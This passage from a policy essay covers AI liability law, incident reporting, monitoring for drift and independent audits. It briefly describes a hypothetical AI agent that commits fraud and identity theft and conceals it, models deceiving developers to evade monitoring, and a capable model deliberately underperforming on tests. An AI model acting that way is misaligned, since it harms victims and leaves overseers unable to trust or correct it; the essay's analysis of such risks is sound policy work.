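Shavell set out the reasoning formally in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let *x* be what a developer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *H* the harm if one happens. Society does best when the developer minimises the total of care and expected harm:

*x + p(x)H*

A developer should keep spending on care until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. If it always pays for the harm it causes, spending up to that point also minimizes its own expected costs, so it chooses the right amount of care out of self-interest.

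Suppose $2 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Expected harm would fall by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million, so the testing is worthwhile. A developer that pays for all harm will do the testing.

Now let *A* be the developer's assets and *q* the probability that it has to pay after causing harm. The developer minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min{H, A}*

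where the last term means the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller. A firm with $30 million can lose only $30 million, however much damage it does. The testing reduces its expected loss from $1.5 million to $0.3 million. It would be spending $2 million to save $1.2 million, so it skips the testing. A firm that could pay in full, but expects to be liable in only 40% of cases, makes the same choice.

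| Developer | Expected payment without testing | Expected payment with testing | Saving | Pays for testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Has $30 million in assets | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Solvent, pays in 40% of cases | $2 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | No |

In this example, having less than $50 million in assets would be enough to make testing not worthwhile for a firm, and so would having less than a 50% chance of having to pay. The two effects also multiply. A firm with $60 million and an 80% chance of paying is above both thresholds, but it would still skip the testing because it would save only $1.92 million, less than the testing costs.

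Regulation avoids this problem by requiring the testing regardless of what the firm expects to pay in damages. But in Shavell's model the regulator knows only the range of harms that firms might cause, so it sets a single standard to fit the average. If it required every firm to do the testing, a firm whose worst accident would cost $20 million would spend $2 million to prevent $0.8 million of expected harm. A firm that could do $1 billion of damage should do much more than the standard requires, but regulation alone would give it no reason to. Regulation works better than liability when firms are similar in the harm they could cause, or when enough of them are unable to pay damages or are hard to sue. Shavell found that using both often works better than either alone.

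The model's results follow from its assumptions, and it includes no data on how companies behave. It is useful here mainly for showing that it matters how much money AI developers have compared with the harm they could do, and how often victims can get compensation from them.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

The legal rule determines what a victim has to prove. Suppose the X-ray company did not test its update on one make of scanner, and a patient examined with that make of scanner died.

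Under *negligence*, the family must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that reasonable care would have prevented the death. The family has a good case if other companies routinely test on every common scanner, but it may lose if none do.

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. US law reserves this mainly for unusually dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. He argues that developing frontier AI belongs with them because it can endanger others even when the developer is careful. The activity must also be uncommon. Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them, so the argument applies more strongly to developers than to deployers.

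*Product liability* depends on whether the product was defective. Under US law, a product can be defective because a copy departs from the maker's design, the design is unsafe, or the warnings are inadequate. In the X-ray case, the family might argue that the company should have warned hospitals about untested scanners. To prove a design defect, plaintiffs in many states have to show that a safer alternative was feasible, which makes the dispute resemble one over negligence. US courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

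In principle, both negligence and strict liability can produce the right amount of care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the theory, explains that their outcomes can still differ because courts need different information to apply them. A court applying negligence has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the company took, while a court applying strict liability needs to know only the harm. If the court cannot observe some kind of care, such as how closely engineers read their test results, negligence gives the company no reason to take it.

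A negligence rule also leaves companies too willing to release products. In the example, a careful developer spends $2 million on testing and the product is still expected to cause $1 million of harm, so the release costs society $3 million. If the product would earn the developer only $2.5 million, it should not be released. Under negligence the developer will release it anyway, because it has taken reasonable care and other people bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for that harm too, and would expect to lose $500,000.

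Weil expects this to matter a great deal for AI. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil thinks courts will likewise consider whether an AI company used the established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system while those techniques were so limited.

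Critics fear that strict liability would discourage useful products. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, companies will still have strong reasons to develop it after paying for the harm. This is convincing when the company keeps most of the benefit. But suppose the release in the example earned the developer $2.5 million and saved hospitals another $2 million that the developer could not charge for. Strict liability would then stop a worthwhile release, because the developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the gain.

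AI agents create a further difficulty because they can do things that would be wrongful if a person did them. In Weil's example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done, and the user has no reason to suspect it. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which may be impossible.

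Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort (a civil wrong) if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, courts would presume that the agent had whatever state of mind they would infer from the same conduct in a human, unless the developer showed otherwise. Courts could therefore decide such cases without settling whether an AI system has a mind.

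### European liability law

The European Union planned two liability laws to go with the AI Act and adopted one, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which replaces rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. A developer is liable even if it was not at fault, provided the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. It can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety while the software remains under its control. The X-ray company therefore could not defend itself by saying that the version it originally sold worked well. In most countries, it could argue that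 nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may matter for new kinds of AI.

The rules on evidence may help victims most. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

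These rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to personal property and loss of personal data. They do not cover financial loss on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses that its AI agent causes. The directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. Discrimination alone does not give rise to a claim either. The directive therefore does not help the job applicant whose career gap counted against her or the borrower whose bank refused nearly everyone in her district.

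The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants more. It would have kept each country's fault rules but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed a causal link between the two. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

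In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and argues for a renewed approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagreed in October about whether to bring back AI liability rules.

### Incident reports

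A court can order disclosure only after somebody has sued, and a victim will not sue unless she knows that a system harmed her. Laws that require companies to report incidents could supply some of the missing facts. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the EU's reporting duty is meant to warn authorities early about harmful patterns and to make providers take responsibility for their systems.

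Article 73 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems such as the CV-ranking software. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a "serious incident" is a malfunction or event that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination can count as a breach of fundamental rights law. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

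The three US state laws cover frontier models and use a narrower category, the "critical safety incident". This includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also includes loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

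| Law | Who reports | To whom | Ordinary deadline | Faster deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours for imminent danger |
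| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | 24 hours for imminent danger |

The EU deadlines are those in the Act as adopted in 2024. The Illinois entries follow the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. In all three states, the 24-hour notice of an imminent risk of death or serious injury goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

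The starting point of each deadline matters as well as its length. In California, the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this with New York's "reasonable belief" standard, under which the period can start once the developer knows enough to think an incident has probably occurred. Illinois uses the same standard. Developers in New York and Illinois therefore have less room to delay reporting by continuing to investigate.

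The definitions leave out some events that investigators would want to know about. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft does not by itself count as a critical safety incident. In Europe, the provider may never learn of the harm. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority, but an employer that never compares its rejections will have no incident to report.

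The reports also do not go to the people who might sue. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The public will get anonymised yearly summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives victims no right to sue over a breach of its duties. It leaves their existing rights intact and lets developers argue that somebody else caused the harm.

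For these reasons the reports will help regulators more than courts. Secret reports do little to raise the chance that a company has to pay for harm. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 40% to just over 50% would be enough to make the solvent firm test its product. Secrecy can be useful, because a report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit, and a company may report more candidly if its rivals and opponents cannot read it. An agency could keep the technical details secret and still help raise the chance of payment by telling injured people that an incident had affected them.

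### Proving who caused the harm

Even a victim who knows about the system has to show that it caused her loss. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and, because of a fault, the software rejects 500 of them instead of 400. The rejection letters don't show which 100 applicants were rejected because of the fault, so each rejected person has a 20% chance of being one of them. Civil courts usually require proof that the fault more likely than not caused the person's rejection, so none of the 500 can win, and the firm pays nothing for the 100 rejections it caused.

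The opposite error is also possible. If the fault raised rejections from 200 to 500, the probability that it caused any one person's rejection would be 60%. All 500 could win, including the 200 whom sound software would also have rejected. One remedy is to award each person a share of her loss equal to the probability that the fault caused it. The firm then pays the right total in both cases, although some people receive money for losses the fault did not cause and others receive too little.

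It is sometimes easier to show that a defect caused harm with software than with a chemical, because an engineer can rerun the applications through a corrected version and see who moves onto the shortlist. This is harder when the employer also used its own judgement. It also works only if the firm kept the applications and the old version, which is why Kretschmer and colleagues' point about knowing a system's inputs is important. A firm that expects to be sued may prefer to keep poor records unless the court will hold missing records against it, as the EU directive allows when a company fails to disclose evidence.

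Presumptions help when part of the technical evidence is missing, but they help less when several companies are involved. If the X-ray software failed because a hospital had changed its scanner settings, the developer will blame the hospital, and the hospital may blame the manual. Rhode Island's bill addresses this by making the developer liable when no one further down the supply chain is at fault. Public authorities can also bring cases that individuals could not. For example, the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack by the company's AI agents.

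### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry enough insurance to pay for the harm they might cause. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's version, in which the required coverage would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the firm with $30 million must insure against the full $100 million, and insurers charge only the expected cost of claims. If the insurer can see whether the firm tests its product, the premium is $5 million without testing and $1 million with it. Testing costs $2 million and lowers the premium by $4 million, so the firm tests. Without insurance, the firm had too little to lose for testing to be worthwhile.

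If an insurer cannot tell whether a firm tests its systems, it has to charge the same premium either way. The firm then saves nothing on its premium by testing, and it may take less care than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Compulsory insurance therefore ensures that victims receive compensation, but it improves safety only if insurers can inspect developers and set premiums based on what they find. Insurers could leave part of each loss with the firm, though a firm with few assets can bear only a small part.

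Insurers price risks from past claims, and new AI systems have few. Claims may also arrive together, unlike most car insurance claims, because a fault in a widely used language model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers might respond with high premiums, exclusions or low limits, and a firm that could not obtain the required cover would have to stop operating. Insurers would then in effect decide who may operate, as a licensing authority does. Because the required amount of cover would depend on a model's capabilities, legislators would also have to judge how dangerous those capabilities are before any harm occurred, a judgment that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

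### Catastrophes and warning accidents

No insurer could cover the worst outcomes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that compensation would be infeasible. If a disaster destroys the company or the courts, nobody will collect damages, so a developer that foresees this has no financial reason to prevent the disaster.

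Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a smaller accident reveals a danger that could have led to a disaster, the court would award *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the disaster that the developer risked. Suppose a system has one chance in 1,000 of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has one chance in ten of first causing a related $10 million accident. If the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected punitive payment is $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. This gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk before any accident happens.

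The calculation depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance is one in 100,000, the right award is $100 million. Experts disagree by at least that much about some AI risks, so the court would have to settle the dispute that Weil wants to keep away from regulators, with only one accident as evidence. Liability works without prior agreement about risk when it covers harms that have happened and that companies can pay for. For other harms, a judge, an insurer or an official has to estimate the risk.

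Existing law is also an obstacle. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, acknowledges that US law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. It describes the reforms as much more controversial than the diagnosis. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Both awards in the example are above that range, at ten and a thousand times the compensation.

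The remedy could also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose the accident is the identity theft by the AI agent. The developer might spend $20 million on a filter that stops its agents from sending bulk email, which cuts the chance of such an accident from 10% to 1%. The developer's expected punitive damages then fall from $1 billion to $100 million. The filter doesn't change the agents' tendency to break the law in pursuit of a goal or the chance of catastrophe, but it makes the accident that might have warned everyone less likely. Weil concedes that companies might have strong incentives to prevent warning accidents without doing much to reduce the larger risk.

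He answers that courts would award these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable one. If the email filter was the cheapest way to prevent the theft, no punitive damages would follow, so the developer would gain no extra reward for installing it. If the cheapest way was to train the agents not to break the law, the damages would be available. This distinction is sensible, but a court would need expert evidence about why the agent acted as it did and which changes would have made it safer in other situations, and researchers often cannot agree on these questions.

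Some of the most informative events would never reach a court. If an engineer notices the agent's plan and stops it before the first email goes out, the near miss injures no one, so no one can claim damages. The state reporting laws may cover such an event if the agent deceived its developer and the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In New York, a large developer that fails to report it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are for failing to report and don't depend on the size of the disaster that the engineer prevented.

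## The case for continuous performance assessment

Suppose a hospital's software used to sort 90% of chest X-rays correctly into urgent and routine, but has sorted only 85% correctly since the hospital replaced its scanners. More patients now wait longer than they should. Most come to no lasting harm, and none of them knows why they waited. The regulator approved the software based on tests with the old scanners, and no single delay is serious enough to prompt a lawsuit or an incident report. The hospital will learn that the software has become less accurate only if someone keeps checking its results.

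Supporters of continuous performance assessment argue that developers and deployers should be responsible for assessing a system as long as it is in use, because updates, new users and new data keep changing how well it works. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that companies can tune a product to pass a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. They treat oversight as a continuing statistical problem of estimating, from the latest data, the risk that a system is exceeding a stated limit on errors or unfairness.

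Waiting for an accident before assessing a system also works poorly when the system fails gradually. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that makes 10,000 decisions an hour about whether to grant access. Its overall scores can stay within the acceptable range while its decisions are systematically wrong for one group of users or based on outdated stored data.

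### The GAO framework

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists 31 practices for agencies and other organisations that use AI, based on published work, 34 interviews and a forum of 23 experts. The practices fall under four principles:

- *Governance* covers goals, roles and risk management. It supplies a purpose to measure the system against, and people with the authority to correct it.
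- *Data* covers where the data came from, how reliable it is and whom it represents, both when developers build the system and when it runs.
- *Performance* covers whether the system's results are consistent with its goals.
- *Monitoring* covers whether the results stay that way, and whether the organisation still needs the system.

GAO divides performance into two levels because components that work on their own can still fail when combined. In the bank's loan system, one component might read incomes from scanned payslips and another might estimate the chance of default. Suppose the first leaves the income blank when a scan is blurred, as its designers intended, and the second treats a blank as zero. Both components pass their own tests, but the bank refuses creditworthy people who sent blurred scans.

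For each practice, GAO gives questions for the assessor and the evidence that would answer them. The table is a selection.

| Level | What the assessor asks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Component | What problem does each part solve, and does it suit the data? | Catalogue of components and specifications; interviews with developers |
| Component | Does each part perform as intended? | Code, models and tests on extreme inputs; the assessor's own test cases |
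| Component | Are its outputs suitable for this use? | Sample outputs and business rules; interviews with lawyers and compliance staff |
| System | Does the whole work reliably under realistic conditions? | Test methods and results, including stress tests and deliberate attacks |
| System | Does it work less well for some groups? | Results for each group; records of attempts to fix the differences |
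| System | Do people supervise it as planned? | Procedures, workload assessments and users' accounts |

Under GAO's framework, each organisation chooses its own measures and how often to check them. GAO sets no numerical limits, and the assessor considers whether the organisation's choices suit the use. Software that detects fraudulent emails needs more frequent checks than software that recognises objects in photographs, because fraudsters change their tactics more often than objects change their appearance. This flexibility lets one framework cover very different systems, but it also lets an agency choose lenient limits, which the assessor then has to show are unreasonable. One participant in the forum doubted that current tests give enough confidence to support strict robustness requirements. Where tests do not give enough confidence, GAO suggests relying less on AI, supervising it closely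 or redesigning it to make it easier to test.

### Post-market monitoring in the EU

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a firm that sells CV-ranking software will have to collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The firm will have to follow the monitoring plan in its technical file. Where relevant, it must also examine how the product interacts with other AI systems, such as the chatbots applicants use to write their CVs. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk.

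The results feed back into risk management. Suppose the data show that the software shortlists people returning from parental leave half as often as others with similar experience. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 9*, the firm has to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring. Its duty to reduce risks covers those that are known or reasonably foreseeable, which includes any that monitoring has revealed. The firm would look for the cause, change the model and repeat its pre-release tests on the new version.

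If the firm has reason to think the product breaks the Act's rules, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 20* requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the product, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, employers. If the fault endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Much of this depends on information that employers have and the firm does not, such as whom they interviewed and hired. Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. Another article requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but they could dispute how much they must hand over. The firm would be wise to settle this in its contracts.

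The firm also writes its own monitoring plan, and the Act does not require it to send the results to an authority at regular intervals. Under the original Act, a binding template for these plans was due by February 2026. Under the amended version, guidance that includes a template is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment software apply.

### Baselines, drift and alarms

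*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, found that monitoring still lacks established best practices and validated methods. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. Participants reported a lack of trusted standards, reliable data on correct answers and agreed limits for deciding when a deviation matters. The report records expert opinion and does not measure how often organisations monitor their systems.

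The basic method is easiest to follow for a system with one task, such as deciding on loans. A bank first establishes a *baseline*, for instance that 4% of approved borrowers default within a year. It also needs figures for separate groups, because the average can hide changes within them. Suppose a tenth of borrowers live in one district and default at a rate of 13%, while everyone else defaults at 3%. If the district's rate rises to 22% and the rate elsewhere falls to 2%, the overall rate is still 4%.

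The bank then watches for two kinds of drift. In *input drift*, which GAO calls data drift, the applicants change. If the bank opens a branch near a university, it will receive more applications from young people with short credit histories. It can see this straight away from the application forms. The change may do no harm, because the model may score young people accurately.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. (GAO uses "model drift" for something similar.) If a large local employer is about to close, loan applications may look the same as last year's, but more of the borrowers will stop repaying. A monitor that compares applications will not detect this, and the bank will learn of the change only from missed payments.

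The bank should set its limits before it sees the results, because otherwise it could always choose limits it had already met. It should also specify who is alerted when a limit is reached and what that person must do. For example, a default rate of 5% might start an investigation, and 6% might return decisions to loan officers.

The right response depends on the cause. If an update introduced the fault, the bank can *roll back* to the previous version, provided it kept a copy and any outside model that version relied on is still available. Rolling back does little about drift, because the old version faces the same changed conditions. The bank would need to retrain the model on recent cases, and loan officers might have to take over until there were enough cases to do so.

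Sometimes an organisation should retire a system altogether. GAO advises organisations to consider in advance what measures would justify doing so, and how they would do it. A model trained on 2019 traffic, for instance, might have been of little use during the pandemic in 2020. The bank might decide to retire its model if two retrained versions in a row miss the limit, or if loan officers do as well without it. GAO also recommends setting conditions for expanding a system, since software built for one hospital's patients may work badly at another.

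### How long detection takes

An alarm needs enough evidence to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Suppose the hospital asks a specialist to check a random sample of the X-ray software's answers. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of checks:

*N = [ (a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²*

Here *p₀* is the normal error rate, 10%, and *p₁* is the error rate that the hospital wants to detect, 15%. The other two numbers express how much risk of a mistake it will accept. If it wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, *a* is 1.645. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting the decline, *b* is 0.842. Then:

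*N = [ (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 252*

A correction that NIST also describes raises this number to 272. Among 252 answers, the hospital should expect about 25 errors if accuracy has not changed and about 38 if it has fallen to 85%. The hospital would raise the alarm at 34 errors.

If the specialist checks five answers a week, collecting 252 checked answers takes about a year. If the software sorts 200 scans a week, it makes ten more mistakes each week than it used to, which adds up to about 500 extra mistakes by the time the hospital has enough evidence. Larger declines can be detected much sooner, but declines that affect only a small group take much longer to detect. The last column assumes that the group makes up a tenth of patients and of the sample.

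| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Checks needed | Time at five checks a week | Time if only the small group is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 252 | About a year | Nearly 10 years |
| 80% | 69 | 14 weeks | More than 2½ years |
| 70% | 20 | 4 weeks | 40 weeks |

These are approximations, and the last row is the roughest because the sample is so small.

The hospital can shorten the wait by paying for more checks. At 50 checks a week, it would need only about five weeks, and it could deliberately check more patients from small groups. Testing more often helps less, because it raises the risk of false alarms. If the hospital ran a separate 5% test on each month's data, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. Some statistical methods allow repeated tests without this problem, but they usually require more data.

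*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a trade-off between false alarms, detection delay, the budget for checking answers and the level of detail about subgroups. A requirement for "continuous monitoring" therefore means little unless it states how large a decline the organisation must be able to detect, in which groups and how soon.

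### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A hospital can pay a specialist to check an AI system's answer, but a bank has to wait to see whether a borrower repays. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model. If a model began to fail in January, the company could be unaware of it until May.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how much this delay can matter. In the simulation, a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors without outcome data gave no reliable warning. A monitor that received outcomes without delay raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but with delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health, it raised none during the simulated period. The paper specified how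 conditions would change, so the result does not show how common such failures are. Its remedy was to simulate plausible changes before deployment to find the weakness, which is an argument for preventive controls.

Researchers have tried to estimate performance without waiting for outcomes. One method uses the model's confidence in its predictions. If it makes 100 predictions and gives each a 90% chance of being right, about 90 should be right. This works only while the confidence is accurate, and concept drift can make it inaccurate. After the employer closes, the loan model may still assign 90% confidence to its predictions about borrowers who have just lost their jobs.

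Two other methods are designed to avoid false alarms. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and Yang (2025), who work at American Express, where late outcomes are a practical problem, adapt statistical quality control to cases where outcomes are not yet available. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between plausible versions of a model to detect changes that make predictions worse, while ignoring harmless ones, such as the arrival of young applicants whom the model scores accurately. The method worked on several image and healthcare datasets, though its results varied between runs and its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions. No such method can rule out a change that affects outcomes without changing the inputs. These methods can help a bank decide where to look while it waits for outcomes, but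 it still needs those outcomes to confirm that the model works.

Some decisions prevent the outcomes that would show whether they were right. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the bank approves 700, of whom 665 repay. Its records show that 95% of its approvals were right. If 240 of the 300 people it refused would also have repaid, only 60 refusals were right, and the bank made the correct decision in 725 of 1,000 cases, or 72.5%. The bank can't calculate this figure because refused applicants never get the chance to repay or default. Retraining on past loans doesn't solve the problem, since those records also leave out the people the bank refused.

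The bank could lend to a random 30 of the 300 people it would normally refuse. If 24 repaid, it would estimate that about 240 of the 300 would have repaid. The estimate would be rough, the bank would lose money on the other six loans, and those six borrowers could end up in debt they can't afford. The bank could limit the damage by making the loans small and choosing applicants just below the cut-off, but it would then learn less about everyone else. A regulator that wants to know about wrongful refusals may have to require such experiments, since a profitable bank has little reason to run them.

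### Models without a single task

A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and discusses symptoms has no single accuracy rate. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes recording how a model responds to chosen prompts and measuring later changes against that record. Suppose an assessor asks a model 100 times what to do about a certain kind of chest pain. At first it recommends emergency care 90 times, a doctor's appointment 8 times and rest twice. After an update, the counts are 75, 20 and 5. Total variation, a standard measure of such changes, is half the sum of the differences. Here it is half of 15 + 12 + 3, or 15 percentage points.

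The figure shows that the model has changed, but a doctor has to judge whether the new advice is worse. If the advice shifts by two points a month in the same direction, comparing it only with the previous month's, with a five-point limit, will never raise an alarm, even though the advice will have moved 24 points in a year. It is therefore safer to compare it with the original record as well.

Outsiders can run simple checks of this kind. *GardenBench* (2026) tests language models daily on a small, inexpensive set of tasks. In a trial run in July 2026, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had made changes to the model after release. The dip may reflect those changes, but scores fluctuate from day to day, so it is weak evidence that the test detected them.

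Measures that are easier to track than accuracy, such as the coherence of answers, can improve while accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such measures on models including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout. In long conversations, accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, even when the tasks did not get harder, while measures of coherence and stability rose. None of the proposed warning signals passed the researchers' tests. These are older models, and newer ones may stay more accurate in long conversations. The result is still a good reason to require a company that reports a substitute for accuracy to show that the substitute falls when accuracy does.

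Monitoring also doesn't settle which measure of fairness to apply when the measures conflict, as they did in the earlier shortlisting example. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in either group.

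### Privacy, cost and responsibility

A bank cannot check whether its model treats ethnic minorities fairly unless it knows or can estimate who belongs to them, and European data protection law generally forbids it to process data on ethnicity. The AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need the data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has since extended the exception to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems, provided the processing is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply. An employer could therefore test the CV software on its own applicants.

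Chatbot logs are sensitive because people discuss their health, marriages and finances. A company can protect its users by giving assessors only summaries, but a summary may show that 3% of conversations concern medicines without showing whether the advice was right. Rao and colleagues also cite legal obstacles: logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and promises of confidentiality to business customers may prevent sharing. One compromise is to let a few assessors read a random sample under strict rules and to share the rest only as summaries.

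Monitoring also costs money. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that developers have no reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them. Employers have little reason to pay for checks that mainly protect rejected applicants, which strengthens the case for requiring those checks by law.

The participants had not settled how often to monitor, who should do it, or who can act on the findings. NTIA recommends that deployers report to developers, which helps when the developer wants the information. If the CV firm is reluctant to lose a product line, employers need to report to someone else who can make it act.

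## The case for independent audits

The CV firm largely checks its own work, before and after release. It may do so honestly and still miss the career-gap fault, because the people who check the software also built it and tend to test for problems they already had in mind. The firm also has little reason to search hard for a fault that could cost it sales. Rejected applicants cannot check for the fault themselves, because the model, the training data and the test results are confidential.

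Supporters of independent audit want a qualified outsider to see that evidence, compare it with stated criteria and report a conclusion that others can rely on. Publishing everything would expose other people's CVs in the training data and could let competitors copy the model, although it would be simpler. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for the companies that train the most capable models. Publishing a full account of a chatbot's safeguards would help people get round them, and few readers could interpret it. Brundage and colleagues also expect outsiders to learn less over time from testing public products, because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test.

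### An audit from start to finish

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing AI that borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance. It was written for internal auditors, who work for the company but not on the product. An outside auditor can follow the same steps if the company hands over the same material. An audit of the CV software might run as follows.

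1. *Scoping.* The auditor establishes what the software is for, which rules it must meet and whom it could harm. She chooses discrimination law and the firm's own published principles as her criteria, and lists carers, disabled people and applicants with foreign qualifications as groups at risk.
2. *Mapping.* She finds out who built each part and interviews them. She then starts a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists how each part could fail, why, and what would follow.
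3. *Artifact collection.* She gathers the documents that the developers should have produced, such as a description of the training data and a "model card" giving the model's intended uses and its results for different groups. If the firm never wrote a model card, she reports that too.
4. *Testing.* She ranks the possible failures by likelihood and severity and tests the most serious ones.
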